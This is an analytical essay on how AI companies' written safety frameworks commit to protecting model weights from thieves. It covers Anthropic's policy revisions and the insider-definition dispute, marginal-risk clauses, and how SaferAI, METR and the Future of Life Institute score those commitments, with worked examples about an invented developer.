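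Karnofsky, a senior person at Anthropic who was defending the policy, then conceded that he had assumed "sophisticated insider" meant someone with authorized access to the weights, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the footnote said something else. Greenblatt had complained six months earlier that nobody had explained the phrase.

The concession also brought many people back within the promise. If only authorized access makes someone a sophisticated insider, then a cloud employee who can physically reach the machine but isn't authorized to use the weights isn't excluded. Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, though he said that this wasn't his decision and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security. Habryka thought Anthropic was unlikely to be so well protected.

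The exchange ended with Habryka and Karnofsky disagreeing about Anthropic's actual defenses, which Habryka couldn't inspect and Karnofsky couldn't describe in detail. They hadn't settled how many people at the cloud companies had authorized access and were therefore excluded from the standard. Habryka thought it might be tens or hundreds, possibly including top executives at Anthropic's competitors. Karnofsky noted that excluding someone from the standard didn't mean Anthropic would tolerate a theft by that person.

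The two men were closer on what the policy should have said. Habryka didn't think hosting Claude in the cloud was reckless, and he had long considered Anthropic's security promises unrealistically ambitious. He wanted the policy's wording to match its intended meaning. He suggested an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, or failing that a different word for the excluded people, or at least a definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also took the episode as a sign that the policy had too much specific detail.

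Karnofsky's view of the danger partly explains this. For models at this level, he mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough. But when Anthropic activated ASL-3, it had described the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", a considerably more demanding goal.

### Whether later policies or audits settled it

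The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026), contained none of Habryka's three fixes. As part of a much broader rewrite, it dropped the section that set out the ASL-3 security standard, including the commitment that the ambiguous footnote qualified. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls", but it doesn't list the attackers those controls must stop or define an insider. An assessor can therefore no longer show that the policy covers corporate espionage teams or that it excludes data center managers.

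Anthropic now addresses insiders mostly in its recommendations to the whole industry. For models that can automate research, it recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest levels of access shouldn't be able to use the model to do catastrophic harm, which it says would probably require restrictions on everyone up to the chief executive. Its own plan is to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This could catch a thief at Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't promise to stop one, and the monitoring may not cover a technician at a cloud company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendation but overstated Anthropic's commitment when he wrote that security must now protect against insiders.

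The proviso about a credible industry-wide safety regime could even exempt some competitors. If such a regime existed and covered Google and Microsoft, the recommended standard would no longer include Habryka's scenario. No such exception applied in 2025.

Before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic had auditors examine the initial design of its controls, and it says they suggested important improvements. It also holds several general security certifications. But it didn't report what any auditor concluded about employees with access to the model weights or about staff at its partner companies.

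Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes the company's own account of how it secures its weights, in an appendix. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR independently assessed a different part of the report and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion there. Outside reviewers can evidently publish unwelcome findings when a company gives them the material. The current policy also provides for a third-party review roughly once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so the reviewers wouldn't have to find out whether a data center manager could take the weights.

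## Security promises that were narrowed or made conditional

A developer that promises strong security for a model it hasn't built yet gives up almost nothing until a model reaches the threshold. The company then has to spend the money, slow its research or hold the model back while competitors carry on. Assessors therefore read frameworks for signs of what a company will do at that point.

Stelling and colleagues mark companies down for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Most frameworks use such phrases about pausing development, so a company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept its word. They also ask who makes the final decision (usually the company's own executives) and whether the company has said in advance what its safeguards will be. If it hasn't, nobody can tell what the promise will require or whether the company is preparing to keep it. Stein-Perlman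 points out that several frameworks openly allow for the possibility that the company will abandon its plans.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made firm, clear security commitments, but another clause let the company lower the required security standard. If a model needed ASL-3 security that wasn't ready, Anthropic would use equally strong interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If it couldn't, it would delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

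### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer reduce its safeguards if a competitor has a comparable model without them. The reasoning is that one more source of a dangerous ability adds little risk once people can get it elsewhere.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed an exception to its commitments only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, traces how the company broadened this exception in the policy's second version. Stein-Perlman collected the exception clauses that three companies had in August 2025, when xAI had none.

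| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Another developer may have built or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it | No specific event; adopting the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether others in the field adopt similar ones | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world |
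| Duty to disclose | Announce the change publicly and share information showing that its safeguards are still the stronger ones | None | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
| Floor | Stay more protective than the other developer, and don't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | None | None |

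Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has promised SL3 for a model that can guide a science graduate through making a biological weapon. A rival, Dunmere, then releases an equally capable model without filters and lets anyone download the weights. Under OpenAI's terms, Larkfield would have to confirm the release, which would be easy. It could then drop to SL1 if it judged that overall risk would barely rise and publicly acknowledged the change. It would also have to remain more protective than Dunmere, but any security at all would meet that requirement because Dunmere's weights are free to download.

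Under Anthropic's terms, Larkfield could also drop to SL1, but it would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press for regulation. Under Google DeepMind's terms, it could relax its security without telling anyone. Lowering security would do little harm in this case, because a terrorist wouldn't need to steal something he could download.

Suppose Dunmere keeps its weights private but guards them badly. Larkfield would struggle to confirm this, because companies disclose so little about their security. Say Dunmere has a 30 percent chance of losing its weights to a terrorist group within a year, while Larkfield and three other developers, all at SL3, each have a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model leaks is 43 percent.

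If Larkfield relaxes to SL2 and its own risk rises to 20 percent, the total rises to 52 percent. Larkfield might call that a small increase. If the other three then follow one at a time, the total rises to 60, 66 and then 71 percent. All four are still better protected than Dunmere, as OpenAI's clause requires. Each company also adds less risk than the one before it, so it can more easily call its own increase small, even though the total risk is higher.

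Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors, one company's lower standard becomes the baseline for the rest. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, responding for the industry, said fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

### Anthropic's promises about states, 2023 to 2026

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that at ASL-3 developers should "provide some defense against state-level attackers" and harden their security against everyone else. It summarized the measures it had in mind and promised a fuller list of those it had implemented once RAND published its report on securing weights, which came out in May 2024.

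In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote its security standard so that it covered state attackers' programs only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Critics objected that Anthropic had never published the list it promised. They also found the new standard vague because it mostly described processes, such as modeling threats and planning audits, instead of concrete measures.

The first objection was only partly right. On the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic published descriptions of 17 kinds of security controls it planned for ASL-3, including fake model weights to lure intruders and approval by a second person for access to the real ones. It said many were already in place but didn't say which, and it called the descriptions non-binding. The 2023 policy had promised a list of the measures the company had implemented. Anthropic described some of those measures in its May 2025 report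 on activating ASL-3.

The change in wording was also a fairly small loss. Almost any precaution would count as "some defense", so nobody could have shown that Anthropic had broken the 2023 promise. Anthropic promised less about states in the 2024 version, but outsiders could tell which attackers it covered. One critic of its vagueness later accepted that a company can't know in advance which measures will matter most, and would waste resources by committing to particular ones.

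The rewrite also removed Anthropic's promise to protect models against distillation, which had been part of the ASL-2 standard then in force. Anthropic explained that no model at that level had reached a dangerous capability threshold.

Anthropic made its strongest promise about security against states in 2025. Version 2.2, which also excluded more insiders from ASL-3, required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. ASL-4 was the planned standard against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that these models might need an even higher one. It also expected to need ASL-4 for models that substantially helped moderately resourced state programs develop weapons.

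Anthropic never wrote the ASL-4 standard. When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it said it had intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models. Outsiders therefore had to guess how strong the promise was. Stein-Perlman compared ASL-4 to SL5, while Williams and Freund equate it with SL4, and no text exists that could settle the disagreement.

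Anthropic dropped the planned standard in version 3.0. It now uses ASLs only for safeguards it already has, because it found that listing controls for future models was "overly rigid". Version 3.0 addresses theft by states only through a recommendation that the industry adopt roughly SL4 security, and through Anthropic's promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and research stronger security.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high security standard, which it could lower if competitors didn't match it. After the change, it starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. They stress that the change didn't reduce any protection already in place.

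Anthropic replaced the old marginal-risk clause with a longer procedure. If it judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. This is more disclosure than any of the three clauses required in 2025. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

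The later 2026 versions still recommend SL4 but change when the recommendation applies. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of progress into one. By version 3.4, the threshold was met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to increase further.

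In July 2026 Anthropic added that steady progress wouldn't meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If a chip shortage halved Larkfield's pace and its model then doubled it, Larkfield's progress would look normal and wouldn't meet that test. But a state with plenty of chips could steal the model and perhaps double its own pace. Unless the model could also replace all of Larkfield's researchers, the recommendation would come too late to prevent a very valuable theft.

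The company also changed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold originally covered models that significantly helped a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that can stand in for one of the few specialists able to develop weapons with effects comparable to the pandemic's. The new threshold therefore requires less harm but probably a more capable model.

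### Findings that commitments weakened

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time "without clear justification". They cite xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks during the study. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so.

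In version 3.0 of its framework, DeepMind merged two precise thresholds for cyberattacks into a vaguer one and stopped naming the internal councils that oversee the framework. It also allowed itself to justify a model's release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors. Stelling and colleagues say version 2.0 had no such provision, although the clause Stein-Perlman quoted had already made DeepMind's adoption of its protocols depend on the rest of the field.

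None of these changes directly concerned the protection of weights. They are evidence of how freely companies revise their frameworks, which matters for security promises but doesn't show that those promises weakened. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company may have learned something, or may have changed its document without changing its practice. They object mainly that neither company published a log of its changes with reasons, whereas Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length. The clearest retreat on theft by states came in that version, so it was explained, though the explanation doesn't make the new promise stronger.

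In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Their criticism was about pauses in general, not security alone, but a pause was also the penalty behind Anthropic's security promise, since the company had said it would stop training if ASL-3 security wasn't ready. Without that penalty, a company faces much milder consequences for missing a security target.

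The institute overstates one finding in its summary. It says reviewers argued that the four companies' retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the detailed findings this is one reviewer's opinion of Anthropic's retreat. That retreat can't explain all the others, because OpenAI's marginal-risk clause was in place by August 2025, six months before Anthropic published version 3.0. The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies, a B-minus.

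Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. This is a reason to treat the grades carefully, but it matters less for the finding that the pledges changed, which anyone can check by comparing the frameworks.

### The companies' defense

Anthropic's main argument is that one company's restraint may achieve little or even backfire. It says that if a careful developer pauses to build better defenses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

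This is a good argument about models that many companies can build. If five developers have equally dangerous models, SL4 at one of them leaves a thief four easier targets. The argument is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because a state that wants the best automated researcher in the world won't settle for a worse one that is easier to steal. Anthropic accepts this in part, since it still promises to follow its own recommendations when it is far ahead. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and that evidence will be hard to get if competitors keep their best models secret.

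Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real but think Anthropic should respond by campaigning harder for regulation. They also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new reports and public goals.

The second argument is that making a promise nobody can keep is itself harmful. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose. Karnofsky describes another danger in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, however.

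What Anthropic published at the time gives some support for this. Two weeks before it released version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. It added that such an ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold wouldn't have required ASL-4, though crossing the next would. A company making such a close call shouldn't face ruin for answering honestly.

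Karnofsky also argues that public targets motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with prompting a concerted effort across the company to reach ASL-3 security, but says the ASL-4 goals were too daunting and abstract to create the same urgency. He says the ASL-3 effort also had a problem, because Anthropic's staff didn't agree on what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to protect against engineers with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier goal in mind, which he thinks the company probably met without some of its most demanding controls.

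If the old promises were unachievable, Anthropic shouldn't have presented them as achievable. In May 2025, a year after RAND called SL5 impossible for the time being, Anthropic wrote that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, Anthropic said the strongest of them might be "outright impossible" without collective action. Karnofsky writes that even when he first promoted such policies in 2023, he thought nobody could protect weights against states if transformative AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting companies to object to whatever they couldn't do, or to work something out later. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

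Williams and Freund conclude that admitting the limits is better than leaving in place a promise the company won't follow, or invoking the marginal-risk clause and having to argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. This seems right, but Anthropic had other options besides promising SL4 and only recommending it. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing or spending on its security goals. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, a figure it could have used for such a commitment. Version 3.4 gives no such figure, although Anthropic could keep a staffing or spending promise whatever its competitors did.

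## Scoring the security parts of written safety frameworks

Readers can see how one company's commitment has changed by comparing the old and new text. Comparing different companies is harder because their frameworks use different terms and vary in length. Some outside assessors record which subjects each framework covers, while others grade how well it covers them.

### Checking whether security appears at all

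METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve frameworks and found weight security in all of them except Naver's. A framework counts if it includes measures to prevent "unauthorized actors" from accessing the weights. An amateur hacker and a foreign intelligence agent are both unauthorized, so a company gets the same entry whichever of them it plans for. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more of its own staff from the attackers it plans for couldn't have changed its entry.

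METR writes that developers commit to preventing theft by "increasingly sophisticated adversaries" as their models become more dangerous, repeating an observation from August 2024, when it had only three policies to compare. A company could also fit this description by going from defending against amateurs to defending against ordinary criminals.

The table is more useful for seeing whether a company ties its security to what its models can do. METR found capability thresholds in only nine frameworks. Cohere, which develops language models, and the chip maker Nvidia both have measures to protect model weights but, as METR reads their frameworks, no such thresholds. METR describes nothing in either framework that would require the company to improve its security when a model becomes more dangerous.

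The eleven out of twelve include xAI, which SaferAI gave 0 percent for its security measures, so the count is not necessarily good news. Both assessments can be right, because SaferAI found that xAI had written only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", without explaining what they were.

### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues give each of their 65 criteria a checklist of what a framework should contain, then score each company from 0 to 100 percent. A 0 means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and a 10 means it barely does. A company gets 25 for partial coverage, 50 for decent coverage with important gaps, 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90 for excellent treatment, and 100 for exemplary treatment. Firm wording also earns a higher score.

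One researcher first scored everything except governance, which a second researcher scored. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process should catch careless errors, but it is weaker than having several people score each framework independently, which would show how often trained readers disagree.

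The ratings used only the frameworks themselves as evidence. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also counted research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. SaferAI stopped counting these because a framework is a formal, continuing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company did once. Counting everything also favored large companies that publish a lot. The drawback is that Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, which describes how employees get access to the weights, did not count toward the company's score.

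A good score therefore doesn't mean that a company has done what it wrote, because the scorers read documents and had no way to see what anyone had implemented. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Yet Semafor, in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), explained a score of 100 percent in an earlier round of these ratings as exemplary implementation of a company's measures. SaferAI's own definitions make this misreading easy, because they describe implementation at the 90 percent level as "complete, robust, and mature".

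The overall scores are also a poor guide to security, because the criteria that deal only with security make up about 6 percent of the total under the study's published weights. Anthropic came first overall with 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33, and the median was 18. Amazon did best on security measures by a wide margin but scored 18 percent overall.

Other broad assessments can have the same problem. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that in April 2026 UC Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for managing risk, and found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees. UC Berkeley called for better documentation and controls in areas including risk assessment and managing models after release. Readers can't learn from either of those areas whether the companies plan for theft by a state.

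### What SaferAI asked about security

Stelling and colleagues ask whether a company has stated, in words and in numbers, how much protection its model weights need at each capability threshold. They also ask whether the company has described its security measures precisely, has proof that those measures would provide the required protection, and has a process for outsiders to verify this.

SaferAI took its criteria from a 2025 proposal for AI risk management by Campos and colleagues, not from RAND, but these questions can be matched to RAND's goals and benchmarks. A required level of protection corresponds to a goal, and a list of measures corresponds to a benchmark. Proof would show that a company will reach its goal if it follows its benchmark.

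The combined score for measures is weighted 60 percent for description and 40 percent for proof. If a company's score for outside verification is higher, it replaces the combined score. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Developer | Required level, in words | Required level, in numbers | Measures described | Proof that they suffice | Outside verification | Combined score for measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
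| Amazon | 50 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 74 |
| Microsoft | 50 | 0 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 49 |
| Anthropic | 50 | 10 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 40 |
| G42 | 90 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| Nvidia | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Google DeepMind | 75 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Cohere | 25 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 19 |
| Meta | 75 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Magic | 50 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
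| xAI | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Few companies do well on both goals and measures. Google DeepMind and Meta state fairly clearly what their security should achieve but say little about how they would achieve it. OpenAI describes in detail the controls it requires for models with "High" capability, but Stelling and colleagues found that it declined to state what would count as enough security.

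Anthropic's 50 percent score for measures is less reassuring than it looks, because the detail is in its description of ASL-2, the weaker standard. The framework listed ASL-2 measures in six categories, from supply chain to offices, but gave only general outcomes for ASL-3, which had applied to Anthropic's best model since May 2025.

Most companies offer little or no proof that their measures would be enough. Under the checklist, a company can earn up to 50 percent for having a process to gather evidence, but it can't score higher without showing in advance that its measures would be sufficient. No company scored higher. Amazon's 50 percent therefore doesn't mean it is halfway to proving its security adequate.

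Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25 percent for testing their defenses. This seems generous to OpenAI, which never stated a security target. Tests can find weaknesses without a target, but they can't show that a company has reached one.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks specify security more precisely than safeguards against misuse, because the best combined score is 74 percent for security and 40 percent for misuse. They suggest that security teams can borrow from established practice, while AI safeguards have fewer precedents. But the comparison depends heavily on Amazon and Microsoft. The median company scores nearly the same on both, with about 28 percent for security and 25 percent for misuse.

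The study treats Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the developers of the most capable models, and none of them scores above 40 percent for security measures. Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations for why smaller companies sometimes have the best text. The leading developers may have something to learn from them, or companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation would be worrying for security, since thieves have the most reason to target the five leading developers.

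### From a passage to a score

G42 has the highest score, 90 percent, for stating a required level in words. Stelling and colleagues support this score with a passage that says it should be "highly unlikely" that a malicious individual or organization could obtain the weights. The passage gives state-sponsored groups, organized crime and terrorists as examples.

Under the checklist, each capability threshold should have a level of protection that the company's defenses as a whole must reach. G42 describes the protection it aims for and how confident it wants to be of achieving it. It sets several levels, each aimed at different attackers, and ties them to what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues therefore judged the levels very well defined.

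They then asked whether the company had expressed the same requirement in numbers. G42 scored 0 because "highly unlikely" could mean a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of theft. Google DeepMind scored 50, mainly because it refers to RAND's security levels. Half marks seem fair, since RAND puts figures on an attacker's staff, time and budget but says only that SL4 would "likely" stop most operations of the relevant class. Averaging the two questions puts Google DeepMind first with 63 percent and G42 second with 45, although G42 scored higher on wording.

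Amazon's 90 percent score for measures came from nearly three pages about its infrastructure. Amazon names its encryption standard and the certified service that manages its encryption keys, so an outsider could ask whether a particular system uses them. xAI's sentence about "appropriate" standards is too vague for an outsider to check.

Amazon scored 50 percent for proof because it applies formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for showing that software behaves as specified, to some critical components. A proof that one component works correctly is valuable, but it can't rule out a bribed administrator or a forgotten copy of the weights. Stelling and colleagues write only that the technique could probably help to prove in advance that a company's measures are sufficient, which implies that Amazon hasn't yet done so.

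### How little the attacker matters

Naming an attacker raises a company's score because it makes the required level of security clearer, but naming a stronger attacker doesn't raise the score further. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, promises that its security will stop organized criminals, and describes the controls in detail. It might get 75 percent for its stated level and 90 percent for its measures. If Larkfield replaced "organized criminals" with "top-priority operations by leading states", it would be promising much more but would get no extra credit on the checklist.

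The change could even lower Larkfield's score. It is much easier to show that a set of controls would stop criminals than that they would stop a thousand-person state operation, so a company that wanted a high mark for proof would do better to choose a weaker attacker.

Some of the real scores look odd for the same reason. Google DeepMind and Meta both got 75 percent for stating a required level in words. DeepMind's levels go up to SL4, which should stop most routine state operations. For Meta, Stelling and colleagues cite its plan to limit access "to a small number of experts" at the highest level of danger. That is a sensible precaution, but it isn't tied to any particular attacker, and it sounds more like a measure than a level of protection.

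Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds that are too lax, because they assess whether it has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is good. For example, Google DeepMind and Stein-Perlman disagree about whether roughly SL2 is enough for models that could help people build biological weapons, and SaferAI's score for stating a level doesn't help decide who is right.

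One of the 65 criteria comes close to that question. It measures whether a company has shown that its safeguards at each threshold would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50 percent, because it gives reasons that link security levels to what a thief might do. OpenAI, Meta, G42, Amazon and Nvidia scored 25 percent, and the rest, including Anthropic, scored 10 or less.

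Companies can't score well here without a limit to compare the risk with, and none has set one as a probability of a given amount of harm. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of less than a 1 percent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

If Larkfield adopted that limit, it could no longer leave out an attacker without explanation. If criminals had a 5 percent chance of stealing its model in a year, and one theft in ten led to damage on that scale, the risk would be 0.5 percent and Larkfield's security would look adequate. Adding a state with a 20 percent chance of stealing the model, and the same one in ten chance of causing the damage, would raise the total to about 2.5 percent. Larkfield would then have to improve its security or argue that the state would be less likely to cause the damage. Such figures would be very rough, but they would be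 specific enough for critics to dispute.

Attackers also improve, and few frameworks account for this. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for tracking changes in risk outside their own models, such as growth in attackers' abilities. Google DeepMind scored 50 percent, partly for monitoring its own progress in speeding up AI research. Meta scored 25 percent for recognizing that a lack of money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Neither passage covers thieves becoming more skilled, although Meserole's testimony describes how quickly AI has made attacks easier.

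Anthropic earned some credit for expecting its security audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling", meaning an outside check of its conclusions about who might attack and how. A proper check could reveal that the company had left out an important attacker. However, Anthropic only expected the audits to include this check, and its score doesn't depend on what any auditor concluded.

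The attackers a company commits to defend against did influence at least one of SaferAI's judgments. Stelling and colleagues write that Anthropic would have scored higher if it hadn't weakened its ASL-3 standard on insiders shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. They are right that the change weakened the standard, but their summary lists "sophisticated insiders" and "state-compromised insiders" as attackers the new version had to resist, when Anthropic had excluded both. A reader who relied on the summary would think Anthropic had promised to stop an engineer who wanted to sell the weights. Stelling and colleagues are also wrong that Anthropic didn't justify the change, since the policy's changelog gave reasons.

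### Secrecy and outside checks

Companies can reasonably object to being marked down for a lack of detail, since a full account of their defenses would help an attacker. Amazon's example suggests that most could say more than they do, because knowing the name of a public encryption standard doesn't help anyone break it. But some measures against states, such as screening for planted employees, work better if nobody outside the company knows how they are done.

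SaferAI's scoring partly addresses this problem, because a high score for outside verification can replace the combined score for description and proof. Suppose Larkfield publishes nothing about its security measures but commits to having independent experts confirm that the measures would stop a routine state operation. It might get 0 percent for description and proof but 75 percent for verification, which would make its combined score 75 percent, one point above Amazon's.

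No company has benefited from this rule. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on verification, with only 25 percent each. Anthropic described plans for independent audits but did not make them mandatory. OpenAI requires independent security audits for models with High capability but gives no detail for its "Critical" level, which would need the strongest protection. OpenAI scored 50 percent on a related question about whether outsiders review how a company monitors its safeguards over time.

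Detailed promises also carry legal risk now that a company can face penalties in California for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues accept this but argue that the risk is the accountability frameworks are meant to provide. They have a point, but a company's lawyers may care more about avoiding a million-dollar penalty than about a better score from a nonprofit, and the company could easily satisfy them by putting less detail in its framework.

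### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that reasonable people might disagree. On this scale, a small disagreement can have a large effect, because there is nothing between 50 and 75 percent. If they had given G42 a 75 for its measures instead of a 50, its combined score would have risen from 34 percent to 49, level with Microsoft. The order of the companies in the middle of the table therefore doesn't mean much. Amazon's lead is more reliable, since it would still have finished first, with 65 percent, if its measures had scored 75 instead of 90.

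G42's scores should be read with extra care because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses several times. The scorers may have been more lenient with a document their own organization had worked on. Even if they weren't, G42 had advice from people with firm views on what a good framework contains, so its text was likely to fit their criteria. That could make the framework better, or only better at meeting SaferAI's criteria.

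The scores don't suggest that G42 was favored across the board. It got 0 percent for stating its required level in numbers and 10 percent for proof that its measures would suffice, and it finished third overall with 24 percent. But its best security score was for clear wording, where advice from SaferAI would help most and the scorers had to rely heavily on their own judgment. The scorers published their reasoning, so someone with no connection to G42 could rescore that part fairly quickly.

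The study is also out of date for Anthropic, because it covers version 2.2 of the company's policy and not the versions released from February 2026 onward. It isn't obvious whether the newer versions would score higher or lower. Anthropic has removed the standard specifying which attackers ASL-3 security should stop, which ought to lower its mark for stating a required level. But it now recommends that the whole industry protect its most dangerous models at roughly SL4. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind high marks for levels that are also recommendations. If it treated Anthropic the same way, Anthropic's score for stating a level could rise even though the company has withdrawn its promise.

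## Why raters disagree about the same companies

SaferAI gives Google DeepMind the best mark among the leading developers for stating how much security its models need. AI Lab Watch gives the company almost no credit for preparing to stop the strongest attackers, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives its safety framework a C. These results can all be right, because the raters asked different questions and looked at different evidence.

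### Where security appears in the FLI index

The index has 37 indicators across six domains. The seven reviewers read evidence sheets on each indicator and gave each company a letter grade for every domain within their expertise. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. FLI sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so each reviewer decides which matter most.

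None of the 37 indicators measures how well a company protects its model weights. Despite its name, "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities" concerns rewards for finding flaws in how a model behaves. Security is covered mainly under "Risk Treatment", one of the four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain. That indicator covers safeguards against misuse, evidence of safety, continuous monitoring and containment, which the institute defines as controlling access to models.

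A few other indicators touch on security. According to the governance sheet, OpenAI requires independent security audits for models with "High" capability, and the sheet on internal monitoring describes Anthropic's plan to search its logs for suspicious insiders. The indicator for existential safety strategy goes further and covers whether a company has "concrete, detailed roadmaps" for defending against terrorists and well-resourced states before it builds critically dangerous systems, which is close to AI Lab Watch's standard. But the evidence under that heading is mostly about alignment research, governance and promises to pause. It describes no company's defenses against states, so the reviewers had almost nothing to grade on that point.

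Security therefore has very little influence on a company's overall result. If an FLI reviewer weighted the four framework indicators equally, Risk Treatment would make up about 4 percent (one twenty-fourth) of the overall score. Containment is one of three kinds of mitigation within Risk Treatment, so it might count for 1.4 percent. At that weight, a company whose containment fell from an A to an F would lose less than 0.06 of a point, about a seventh of the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). By comparison, AI Lab Watch gave security 12 percent, and the criteria that deal only with security make up about 6 percent of SaferAI's total.

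Since companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting weights, the institute says it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. These assessments seem to be mainly tests of whether a model could help hackers. They are a poor substitute, because a company could run them well and still leave the model on a badly guarded server.

### What the framework grades can't show

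Anthropic's framework got a B-minus, OpenAI's a C-plus, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C-minus and xAI's a D. On the grading scale, a B means a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight, and a C means a basic one that lacks clear thresholds or detail about governance. Nothing in the scale refers to attackers, so a company could earn a B with a well-organized plan that would stop only amateurs.

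In its summary of the reviewers' comments, the Future of Life Institute credits only one company, Google DeepMind, for its security standard, which it calls a "sound RAND-based security-level mapping". DeepMind still came third, perhaps because the reviewers also criticized it for having no clear decision-maker on safety and no audit.

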